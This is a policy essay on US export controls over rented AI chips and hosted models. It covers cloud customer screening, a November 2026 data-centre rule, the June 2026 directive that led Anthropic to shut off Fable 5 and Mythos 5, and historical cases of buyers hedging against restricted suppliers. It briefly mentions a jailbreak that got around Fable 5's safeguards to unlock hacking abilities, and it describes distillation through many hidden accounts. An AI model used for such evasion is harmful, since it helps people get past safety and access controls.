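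### What the provider can see and stop

A customer that rents chips from a cloud provider brings its own software and data. The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer has and for how long, how much electricity the chips draw and how much traffic passes between them. It usually cannot read the customer's code, data or models, because the contract forbids it or the customer encrypts them.

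The provider can still estimate how much computing a customer does and what kind it is. A customer that rents 2,000 H200s for 60 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one twenty-fifth of the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model. Steady work on all the chips at once, with heavy traffic between them, suggests training. Work that rises in the morning and falls at night suggests that the customer is using the chips to answer people's requests. But the provider cannot tell from this whether the model is for translating contracts or designing missiles.

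The provider of a hosted model can read each request and each answer, unless it has promised a customer not to. It can refuse a request, slow down a heavy user or change the model. Its weak point is that it may not know who is asking, because a customer's app may pass on requests from a million people.

| | Rented chips | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider can see | The account, the number of chips, hours, power and traffic | The account, the requests and the answers |
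| What it usually cannot see | Code, data and purpose | The people behind a customer's app, and what they do with the answers |
| What it can refuse | More chips or more hours | A particular request |
| What the customer keeps after a cut-off | Any model it has trained | The answers it has received |

A tenant that has spent three months training a model in the cloud can copy the weights to its own computers in a few hours, so closing its account afterwards only stops it from training another there. A provider that wants to prevent a tenant from training a dangerous model therefore has to notice before the training ends. If the tenant is using the chips to run a model for its customers, closing the account stops the service at once.

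### The case for renting instead of selling

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, the policy researcher who proposed selling chips subject to security conditions, argued for regulating chip rentals. An official who licenses the sale of a chip makes one decision about a machine that may run for years. With rented chips, the government can limit how much computing power a customer gets and have it suspended at any time.

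Egan and Heim proposed "know your customer" rules like those for banks. Cloud companies would find out who is behind each very large account, keep records and report customers who seem risky. Customers below a size threshold would be unaffected. In 2024 Heim, Egan and several colleagues added that providers mostly already have the data they need to estimate how much computing a customer has done, and to tell training from inference, without reading anything confidential.

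Renting can also bring in more money than selling. An American company that sells a B300 receives $40,000. If an American cloud company instead rents it out for 80 per cent of the hours in four years, at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour, it takes in about $84,000. The cloud company has to cover the chip, the building and the electricity from that revenue, but it still owns the chip at the end.

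The argument assumes that the cloud provider is American, or at least answers to the American government, but often neither is true. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia, then sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. Nvidia was paid for the chips, but Megaspeed, which is not American, collected the fees for using them and was in the best position to monitor the customers.

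### Hidden customers, copied answers and privacy

A provider can check its direct customer, but the customer may be renting for someone else. iFlyTek, a Chinese company under American restrictions, rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies that want to get around the controls on physical chips.

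Checking customers is much easier when there are few of them and each one is large. If investigating who owns a customer costs $5,000, a cloud company with 500 customers that each rent more than 700 chips could investigate all of them for $2.5 million, which is little compared with the rent. A model provider with a million business accounts would have to spend $5 billion to do the same.

The model provider would have to rely on automatic screening instead. If 1,000 of its million accounts are secretly used for restricted companies, and its software flags 90 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the honest accounts, it will flag 900 hidden accounts and 19,980 honest ones. More than 95 per cent of the flagged customers will have done nothing wrong. The provider can investigate all of them at great expense, or cut them off and lose a lot of legitimate business.

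Hidden accounts can also help a developer imitate a hosted model. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to give similar ones. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with one of OpenAI's models, then trained a small model called Alpaca on them. Alpaca picked up much of the larger model's way of following instructions, but general ability is harder to copy. An imitator also needs its own chips, so distillation weakens control over a hosted model but gives away less than releasing the weights would.

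A provider can slow distillation by limiting the number of requests per account. If the limit is 10,000 a month, someone who wants 10 million answers within two months needs 500 accounts. The limit therefore works only as well as the provider's checks of its customers' identities.

Remote access appeals to the exporting government because the supplier can see how customers use it, but buyers may dislike this. A foreign ministry does not want an American company to be able to read its drafts, and American law can compel American providers to hand over data they store abroad. Encryption can hide a tenant's data from the owner of the chips, but then the owner cannot inspect it for misuse either. Encryption also does not stop a company from closing an account, so a government that wants local control will still object to depending on one.

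Heim and Egan's approach protects privacy fairly well for rented chips, because hours of use and traffic reveal little about a customer's secrets. Privacy and monitoring conflict more with a hosted model, because a provider cannot spot someone using it to write malicious software without looking at the requests or having another program do so.

### The gap in American law

For years BIS did not treat remote use as an export. It said in a written opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software on American servers, provided that foreigners could not download the program or receive its code or any controlled technology. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

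Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's guide, adds an opinion from 2011. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and companies had widely relied on them. Their reasoning suited an online spreadsheet, whose foreign users receive nothing they could take away and study. It suited AI chips less well, because customers can use a chip's computing power without possessing the chip. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

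For a time exporters were unsure even whether sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence. BIS had required licences for sales to these subsidiaries since November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration decided not to enforce that system.

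The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that it had not. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) nevertheless let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until BIS told them otherwise. The guidance did not cover renting, so a Chinese subsidiary that could not buy chips in Singapore could still rent them from a data centre there.

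The House of Representatives passed a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would let BIS regulate foreigners' use, through the internet or a cloud service, of items its regulations already cover. Companies would have to check customers more closely and document individual transactions, and *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advises them to prepare for this.

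The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act has two Republican and two Democratic backers, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Act still needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it as pending legislation on 4 December 2026.

### The November 2026 rule

The old opinions still partly apply under the rule that took effect on 19 November, because it regulates the chips, not the renting of access to them. The licence requirement for chips in foreign data centres applies only if the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

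According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for "significant" is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200s, or 222 of its newer B300s, so a data centre could supply three full racks of 72 B300s without a licence, but not four.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s with a combined TPP of about 2.7 times the threshold, so a Chinese company using the largest cluster of such chips allowed without a license would need about 2.7 times as long to train the same model. The limit therefore leaves room for most ordinary business and even for slowly training a model of 2024's standard, but it would severely handicap a company trying to match the best models of 2026.

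An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators. It could use them to serve its users, but they would help little with training one large model, which requires fast connections between the chips.

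The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its findings, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Many of them had reportedly been doing the reverse.

The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Jakarta buys chips to serve Indonesian banks and later starts supplying a large Chinese customer, the change of use requires a licence, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. The rule still applies when the chips are inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value. Exporters and data centres must check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.

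Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests BIS was relying mainly on the data centres' need for more chips. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The threat is strong only while operators have no good alternative to Nvidia. An operator that could get enough chips from Huawei could keep its Chinese tenants and do without American deliveries.

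Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping and social media sites, do not need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat than systems for training or running advanced models. The exemption lets a Chinese-owned shopping site keep serving customers in Thailand, but it is hard to police. A data centre operator may not be able to tell from the number of chips and the traffic between them whether a tenant is training a recommender or something else, so the operator may have to ask for more information than tenants usually give.

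Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil even when there is no Chinese customer, and the Commerce Department can add other countries to the list. American companies there are exempt only if the exporter files reports. The exemption follows the renting argument, since Washington can supervise Amazon more easily than Megaspeed. Host governments will probably notice that it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local ones.

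The exemption does not apply to the control on data centres. An American company in Malaysia can receive chips without the country licence, but an exporter still needs permission if it knows the chips will supply a Chinese company above the threshold. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licensing requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

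BIS reviews rentals more leniently than sales. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt wants to buy H200s, BIS presumes denial, but if a German data centre wants to rent the same chips to that subsidiary, BIS decides case by case. The leniency is defensible if the data centre keeps good records and would cut the subsidiary off when asked. But if the subsidiary is training a model, it may make little difference whether it owns the chips or rents them.

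The new requirements apply to overseas data centres. They appear not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology says the Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap. Until it passes, foreign cloud providers may face stricter rules than American ones, even though the US government has far more influence over American providers.

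BIS normally writes such rules and asks other agencies for comments, but it said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says that it complies with American export controls.

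AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expected the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would. That seems right, because customers of a blacklisted cloud provider can move to another provider, while the rule applies to all providers. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of that business may only be waiting for a licence, and other customers may take the chips, so the figure measures disruption better than lasting loss.

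Nanos and his colleagues also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware ended up in China. That would be roughly a million chips if they were all H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling. This is above Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling through 2025 but within its range. Chips sent to a data centre in Malaysia can be rented out there or shipped on to China, which is why the government wanted both the country licences and the control on renting.

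### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to get a licence before any foreigner used its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the underlying model, had powerful abilities to find and exploit software flaws, and Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards to block those abilities. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

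Anthropic said it had no way to exclude only foreigners at such short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Its less powerful models kept working. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight, about seven hours after the letter arrived. No government could have withdrawn a published model this way, even over several years.

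The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked Mythos's hacking abilities in one specific case and could get similar results from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the directive failed the test of foreign availability, because an attacker could have switched to another company's model. But the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the jailbreak was.

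Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Dean Ball, who had helped design the AI export programme, called the directive "simply cartoonish". He could not see why an administration that wanted to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using American models.

Others had less sympathy for the company, which had itself described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if you keep calling your product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

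### The legal basis

This was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence without changing the published rules for everyone else. It cited two Commerce Department powers. The 2018 export control statute lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

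Mayer Brown found problems with how the department used both powers. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The letter covered the models themselves, whereas the earlier control in the AI Diffusion Rule had covered weights. It also treated use through an API as an export, contrary to the three opinions BIS had left on its website.

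The government had a stronger case for using the military intelligence power against this danger than for applying it to everyone the letter covered. Mayer Brown thought Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation is tied to particular countries, and no earlier order had used it to require licences for every foreigner. The firm also thought the Remote Access Security Act counted against the government, since Congress would hardly need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that is in doubt.

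Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority. Because the directive is no longer in force, the court may never rule on that argument, much as the relaxation of the encryption rules kept Daniel Bernstein's case from setting a lasting precedent.

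### From nationality to named organisations

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

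In return, Anthropic committed to give the government new models to test before release and to assign researchers to security problems that concerned officials. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The directive lasted 18 days, but the government's influence over Anthropic's releases is likely to last longer, because the company knows the government could send another letter.

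Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans because an online account reveals very little about citizenship. A payment card shows where a bank is, and an internet address shows roughly where a computer is, if the user has not disguised it. Export law usually distinguishes a permanent resident from a colleague on a temporary visa, but neither the card nor the address does. A company that uses the model in its own product would have to find out the same about all its customers.

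With more time, Anthropic could have asked every user for a passport or proof of residence. If each check cost $1, an illustrative figure, checking 300 million users would cost $300 million, which a company worth nearly a trillion dollars could afford. It would lose more from customers who refused or gave up. Even then, a foreign spy could use an American's account, so the checks would exclude an honest foreigner in Toronto more easily than the spy the government was worried about.

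The 26 June letter worked better because the government chose organisations it trusted and let them decide which employees needed the model, instead of sorting people by nationality. A Canadian engineer at an American electricity company could now use Mythos 5, while an American without a trusted employer could not. This approach is practical for a dangerous specialist tool with about a hundred customers, but not for a general product with hundreds of millions of users.

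The November rule also deals with organisations. A data centre has to find out where its large tenants' parent companies are based, which can be difficult when the owners hide their identity, but it does not have to check anyone's citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works for a bank in Singapore can use as many chips as the bank rents.

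## Reliability of the supplier: how restrictions change what buyers adopt

For 18 days in June 2026, companies that had built products on Anthropic's newest public model lost access to it because of a government letter that was not addressed to them. Nothing in their contracts could have kept the service running. They regained access, but learned that they could lose it suddenly.

Supplier reliability is a buyer's expectation that access will continue on known terms. It depends on both the supplier and the supplier's government. Buyers worry about delays and changing rules as well as cut-offs. A company that always gets its licence in the end may still look elsewhere if it can't tell whether the wait will be one month or nine.

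The argument for open export depends on buyers trusting the supplier enough to stay. A restriction aimed at a rival can weaken that trust among friendly customers too.

### Hubs and the power to cut off

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that globalisation often makes countries depend on each other unequally, contrary to what many scholars expected, because newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A few hubs then carry most of the traffic, and many of them are in the United States.

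Farrell and Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for when governments coerce other countries through networks that companies built for efficiency. A government with legal authority over a network hub can do this by collecting information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or by shutting others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. SWIFT expelled as many as 30 Iranian banks in 2012, under pressure from the United States and the European Union. In 2018 the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened sanctions again, this time against European wishes. SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions, and Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, began to discuss separate European payment channels.

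American governments were more restrained with the internet than with finance. They collected enormous amounts of intelligence through American technology companies but seldom told those companies to cut anyone off. Farrell and Newman attribute this restraint to officials' belief that an open internet served American business and spread democracy, and to their lack of the legal tools they had in finance. The restraint probably made it easier for foreigners to adopt American services, though the surveillance caused an uproar when Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

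When an AI model is offered through an API, the provider's government can cut off users and, if the law lets it obtain the records, monitor them. Chips mainly give it the power to cut off buyers, and published weights give it neither power. With the June 2026 directive, the US government used a chokepoint much like those it had not used on the internet.

### A model of coercion and hedging

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, worked out how other countries should respond to such power. Their basic model concerns financial services, which become more productive as more people use them. One dominant country supplies a global service, and every other country has a smaller service of its own. Events happen in this order:

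1. Each government sets policy for its own companies. It can subsidise the home service or restrict use of the foreign one. It has to do this in advance, because nobody can build a financial system in the weeks after a cut-off.
2. The dominant state makes each foreign company an offer. The company must pay or do something else the dominant state wants, or it will lose access to the global service.
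3. The company accepts if complying costs it no more than losing access would. The dominant state can therefore demand the whole difference between what the company earns with the global service and what it would earn without it.
4. The companies produce and trade under whatever terms they have accepted.

The dominant state takes everything it can, so the company ends up no better off than if it had refused. The company's government anticipates this, so it cares only about how well its companies would do after a cut-off. Any use of the foreign service makes that outcome worse by taking business from the home service. In the basic model, every government therefore blocks the foreign service completely.

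Suppose the global service is worth 100 a year to a country. The home service is worth 50 if people neglect it, and 60 if everyone in the country uses it.

| | Country keeps | Dominant state gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country relies on the global service, with no promise of restraint | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Country uses only its home service | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Country relies on the global service, with demands capped at 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

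Unless the dominant state promises to limit its demands, the country chooses its home service, which gives it 60, over the global service, which would leave it with 50. The dominant state then gets nothing, and the two together get 40 less than they would with the global service. If the dominant state promises to demand only 20, the country uses the global service and keeps 80, and the dominant state gets 20 instead of nothing. The country would choose the global service under any cap below 40.

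The promise has to be binding, because once the country relies on the global service, its own service is worth only 50 again, and the dominant state could gain another 30 by breaking its word. A country that expects this will not join. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations can make such promises credible, even when the rules constrain only the dominant state. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) similarly describes the institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as commitment devices within an order that also served American interests.

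When one country protects itself by leaving a global service, the service becomes less useful to the remaining countries, which then have more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

In the model, the dominant state wants other states to depend on it more than is efficient. It discourages them from using their home services because it can demand more when their alternatives are weaker. A wary foreign government may see an American package of everything from chips to applications as an attempt to create this dependence, even if the Commerce Department doesn't intend it that way.

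Complete separation is an extreme result, as Clayton and colleagues acknowledge. It comes partly from assuming that the dominant state will certainly use its power fully. If it instead does so with probability *q* and otherwise asks for nothing, relying on the global service in the example is worth 100 − 50*q* on average, which is less than 60 only if *q* exceeds 80 per cent. The basic model also has only one dominant state, while buyers of AI can choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

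A more useful result for AI is that a dominant state's power falls quickly as the first alternatives appear. Clayton and colleagues find a large difference between controlling 95 per cent of an input and controlling 85 per cent. The drop triples the supply outside the dominant state's control, from 5 per cent to 15, which can be enough for a medium-sized country to withstand a threat. A country can therefore gain much of the security it wants without giving up most of its trade.

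### Satellites without American parts

In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and the satellite manufacturers helped investigate. The US government concluded that China had learned too much about rockets, which are similar to missiles. Congress then moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the munitions list, effective in 1999, which put them under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

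The new rules were aimed at China but also covered exports to allies. An American manufacturer needed approval even to discuss technical details with a customer or get insurance in London. According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003 instead of from Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared delays. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium.

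The French company Alcatel advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without American parts, which it could launch cheaply on Chinese rockets. Its market share doubled from about 10 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2004. Other foreign companies developed their own versions of parts they had bought from Americans. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), the engineer Rick Fleeter said that if American suppliers had been more open, "nobody would have developed their own star tracker", the sensor that measures which way a satellite is pointing.

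American satellite manufacturers lost market share. The Space Review reported that their share of commercial communications satellites averaged 83 per cent before 1999 and 50 per cent afterwards. A 2007 government study, which covered satellite manufacturing more broadly, found that the American share fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. In that study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006, about 1 per cent of American space revenue.

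In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, Hoffner (2020) disputes that the controls caused the fall in the American share. The dot-com crash bankrupted several American satellite companies at about the same time, and Europe and China had their own reasons to build space industries. The American share had recovered to 69 per cent by 2013, while commercial satellites were still on the munitions list.

The timing supports Hoffner. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, often three or more years after the order, and the first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005. Most of the decline had happened by then, so ITAR-free satellites can explain very little of it. Orders lost to ordinary European satellites could explain more, and The Space Review names some of the customers, though it too accepts that the downturn and foreign governments' policies played a part.

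The ITAR-free satellite also turned out to contain American parts. SpaceNews reported that the State Department and Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, agreed that American suppliers had been mislabelling their hardware since 2000. By 2013 Thales could no longer ship satellites of this design to China. It had launched about half a dozen satellites and payloads on Chinese rockets, but it booked an American SpaceX rocket for its next customer, Turkmenistan, according to SpaceNews. In an April 2026 interview published by Space Intel Report, the company called American restrictions "a risk, not a showstopper" and said it still spent more than $100 million a year in the United States.

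The satellite controls drove away some allied customers and encouraged some foreign suppliers, but there is little sign that they permanently reduced America's share of the market. Suppliers found it much harder to remove every American part from a complex product than to advertise it as free of them.

### Huawei and the standards committees

Published standards fall outside American export controls, but the discussions that produce them may not. An engineer who explains an unpublished design to a standards committee shares technology with every company on it. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies had to ask whether they could still take part in committees that included Huawei.

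Within a week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a temporary licence that covered work on 5G standards, and in June 2020 it issued a longer-lasting exemption. American companies found the exemption's definitions unclear, and it did not cover the other listed companies that sat on the same committees. According to BIS's 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, some American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies. Those bodies also began to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet.

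The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the exemption to everyone on the Entity List in September 2022. In its press release, *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation* (2022), BIS acknowledged that uncertainty over licences had undermined American leadership in standards. But the exemption still did not override separate controls on particular users and uses, and BIS had applied such controls to more than 400 newly listed organisations since June 2020. One group told BIS that its lawyers would probably keep it out of meetings. In 2024 BIS stopped applying the regulations to low-level technology and software that companies share to develop or use a published standard.

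BIS took five years to fix a side effect that it had noticed within a week. The evidence of harm comes from companies' complaints and BIS's own account, and neither shows how many standards turned out differently. But BIS's judgment that the loss of American influence "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology with listed companies is significant, because BIS had every reason to defend its original action.

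### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor executes, and anyone may design a chip that uses it. Researchers at Berkeley began it in 2010, and a non-profit foundation in the United States took charge of it in 2015. The US government had never restricted it.

By 2019, members of the RISC-V Foundation were worried. Calista Redmond, its chief executive, told Reuters that people around the world had said they would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were not an American organisation, as the South China Morning Post reported. The foundation became a Swiss association in March 2020. RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V* explains that the move was not a response to any one country or event, and that it reduced uncertainty without getting around any existing restriction.

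RISC-V's members changed the organisation's legal home but kept the technology. This was an easy precaution that protected them only in part, because American members must obey American law wherever the association is registered. The existing standard was already public, so members were worried about whether they could help develop the next version. Foreign companies that adopt MCP or A2A could have the same concern, because the foundation that runs those protocols is part of the Linux Foundation, which is American.

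### Why free GPS was not enough

Anyone can use the civilian signals of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) for free and build a receiver from the published specification. Europe and China still built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, at great expense.

The European Commission's *Galileo*, its 1999 case for a European satellite navigation system, warned of "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" if others controlled navigation that European safety depended on. It also warned that the service might change or become expensive. American officials argued that Europe did not need a second system because GPS was free. The Commission replied that this did "not hold water" because Galileo would be free too, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure*.

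SpaceNews reported that the fear that Washington might switch off GPS was a driving political motive for Galileo from the start. American officials had "gone hoarse" explaining that a joint civil and military board oversaw GPS, but the United States could change that arrangement on its own, so the reassurance was not a binding promise of the kind in the economic model.

China also had a military reason to build BeiDou, its equivalent of GPS. Chan reports in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* that a retired senior military official traced the project to an episode during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis. But Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski (2014) point out in *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* that support for it was not always firm, even in China.

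GPS has an open specification, but its users don't control the service. A GPS receiver is useless without satellites, which the American military operates. In this respect GPS is more like an AI model behind an API than like TCP/IP, which anyone with a copy can use to run a network. Publishing the API's format would not make the service any harder to withdraw.

Europe might have built Galileo even if America had been more trustworthy, because it also wanted the jobs and the industry. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* compares the decision to earlier ones to build the Ariane rocket and Airbus aircraft, though it calls independence the chief reason. Europe designed Galileo to work alongside GPS, so Europeans could protect themselves against losing GPS while still using it.

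### What buyers of AI have done so far

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that foreign governments and companies learned from the June directive that "depending on American AI is itself a risk". They cite several announcements that followed in quick succession. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

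Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. The marketing may well have been a response, but Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, and work on Rio's model must also have begun before the directive. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had chosen Qwen for national models in 2025. Earlier American policy might have influenced them, but so might Qwen's quality and price.

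Statements, purchases and replacements are quite different kinds of evidence:

| Case | What has happened | How well it shows hedging against American restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's model | A company advertised freedom from export controls | Shows what the seller thinks customers fear |
| Palantir's advice to use open models and "control their fate" | An American contractor published a recommendation | Shows concern, but not that customers acted on it |
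| National models in Singapore and the Emirates | Developers built them on Qwen | Real adoption, for several possible reasons |
| Qatar's national AI company | It is due to receive up to 100,000 American chips | A sovereign programme that adds to American sales |
| France's health data | The government replaced Microsoft's cloud with a domestic one | A real replacement, though of a cloud service and not a model |
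| China's limits on H200 imports | Officials kept a better foreign chip out | Strong, but also protects Huawei |

China's behaviour is closest to that in the economic model, since it restricts the foreign product and supports its own. But China is also America's main rival and the target of the controls, so its response is a poor guide to what Brazil or Indonesia will do.

"Sovereign AI" can mean a national model, a local data centre or a domestic chip industry, and only the last would end a country's dependence on Nvidia. Chatham House argues that American unpredictability should make middle powers careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, and that the growth of sovereign AI programmes reflects this. But a government that reacts by building its own data centre will usually fill it with American chips, so total spending on such programmes is a poor measure of how much countries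 are hedging.

Figures on Chinese models have the same weakness. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that these models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and that developers have made more than 200,000 models from Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open models at roughly 61 per cent of use among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026. Even allowing for the different measures, that is a large rise from an average of 13 per cent of all use in 2025. But the rise began well before the directive, and the models' low prices may be part of the reason for it.

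China's proposed export controls give buyers a similar reason to worry about Chinese suppliers. The October 2026 draft has had little time to affect anyone's choices, and there seems to be no public record of a foreign customer leaving Qwen or DeepSeek because of it.

### The reply that buyers hedge anyway

Defenders of American restrictions can answer that large countries always want their own technology and that most customers buy the best product regardless. The histories give them a good deal of support. American satellite makers recovered while the controls were still in force, people kept using GPS after its rivals appeared, and Chinese companies have paid three times the old price for servers with Nvidia's chips.

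The risk of a cut-off can reduce a supplier's influence without reducing its sales. Suppose a bank in Jakarta would lose $100,000 for every day without its American model, so that an 18-day cut-off would cost it $1.8 million. If it could avoid the whole loss by keeping a Chinese open model tested and ready, at an invented cost of $300,000 a year, doing so would be worthwhile once the yearly chance of such a cut-off exceeded one in six. The bank would still pay for the American model, so the supplier's revenue would not change, but a threat to withdraw the model would no longer worry the bank much.

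Hedging against the loss of a supplier is hard to see in market-share figures, and open-weight models have made it cheap. Europe had to launch its own satellites to protect itself against losing GPS, but a bank can download a fallback model for free and pay only to keep it ready. Backup chips are harder to get because they have to be manufactured, and Huawei cannot yet make enough for China. American restrictions are therefore likely to change buyers' choice of model sooner than their choice of chip.

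A promise of restraint would be worth most for models, because buyers can currently leave them easily. The US government is unlikely to promise that it will never cut off a dangerous model, and probably shouldn't. But it could commit in law to published criteria, notice outside emergencies and independent review. The November 2026 chip rule already gives data centres with Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence, whereas Anthropic's customers got a few hours. Foreign buyers will also want to know what limits would come with the Remote Access Security Act.
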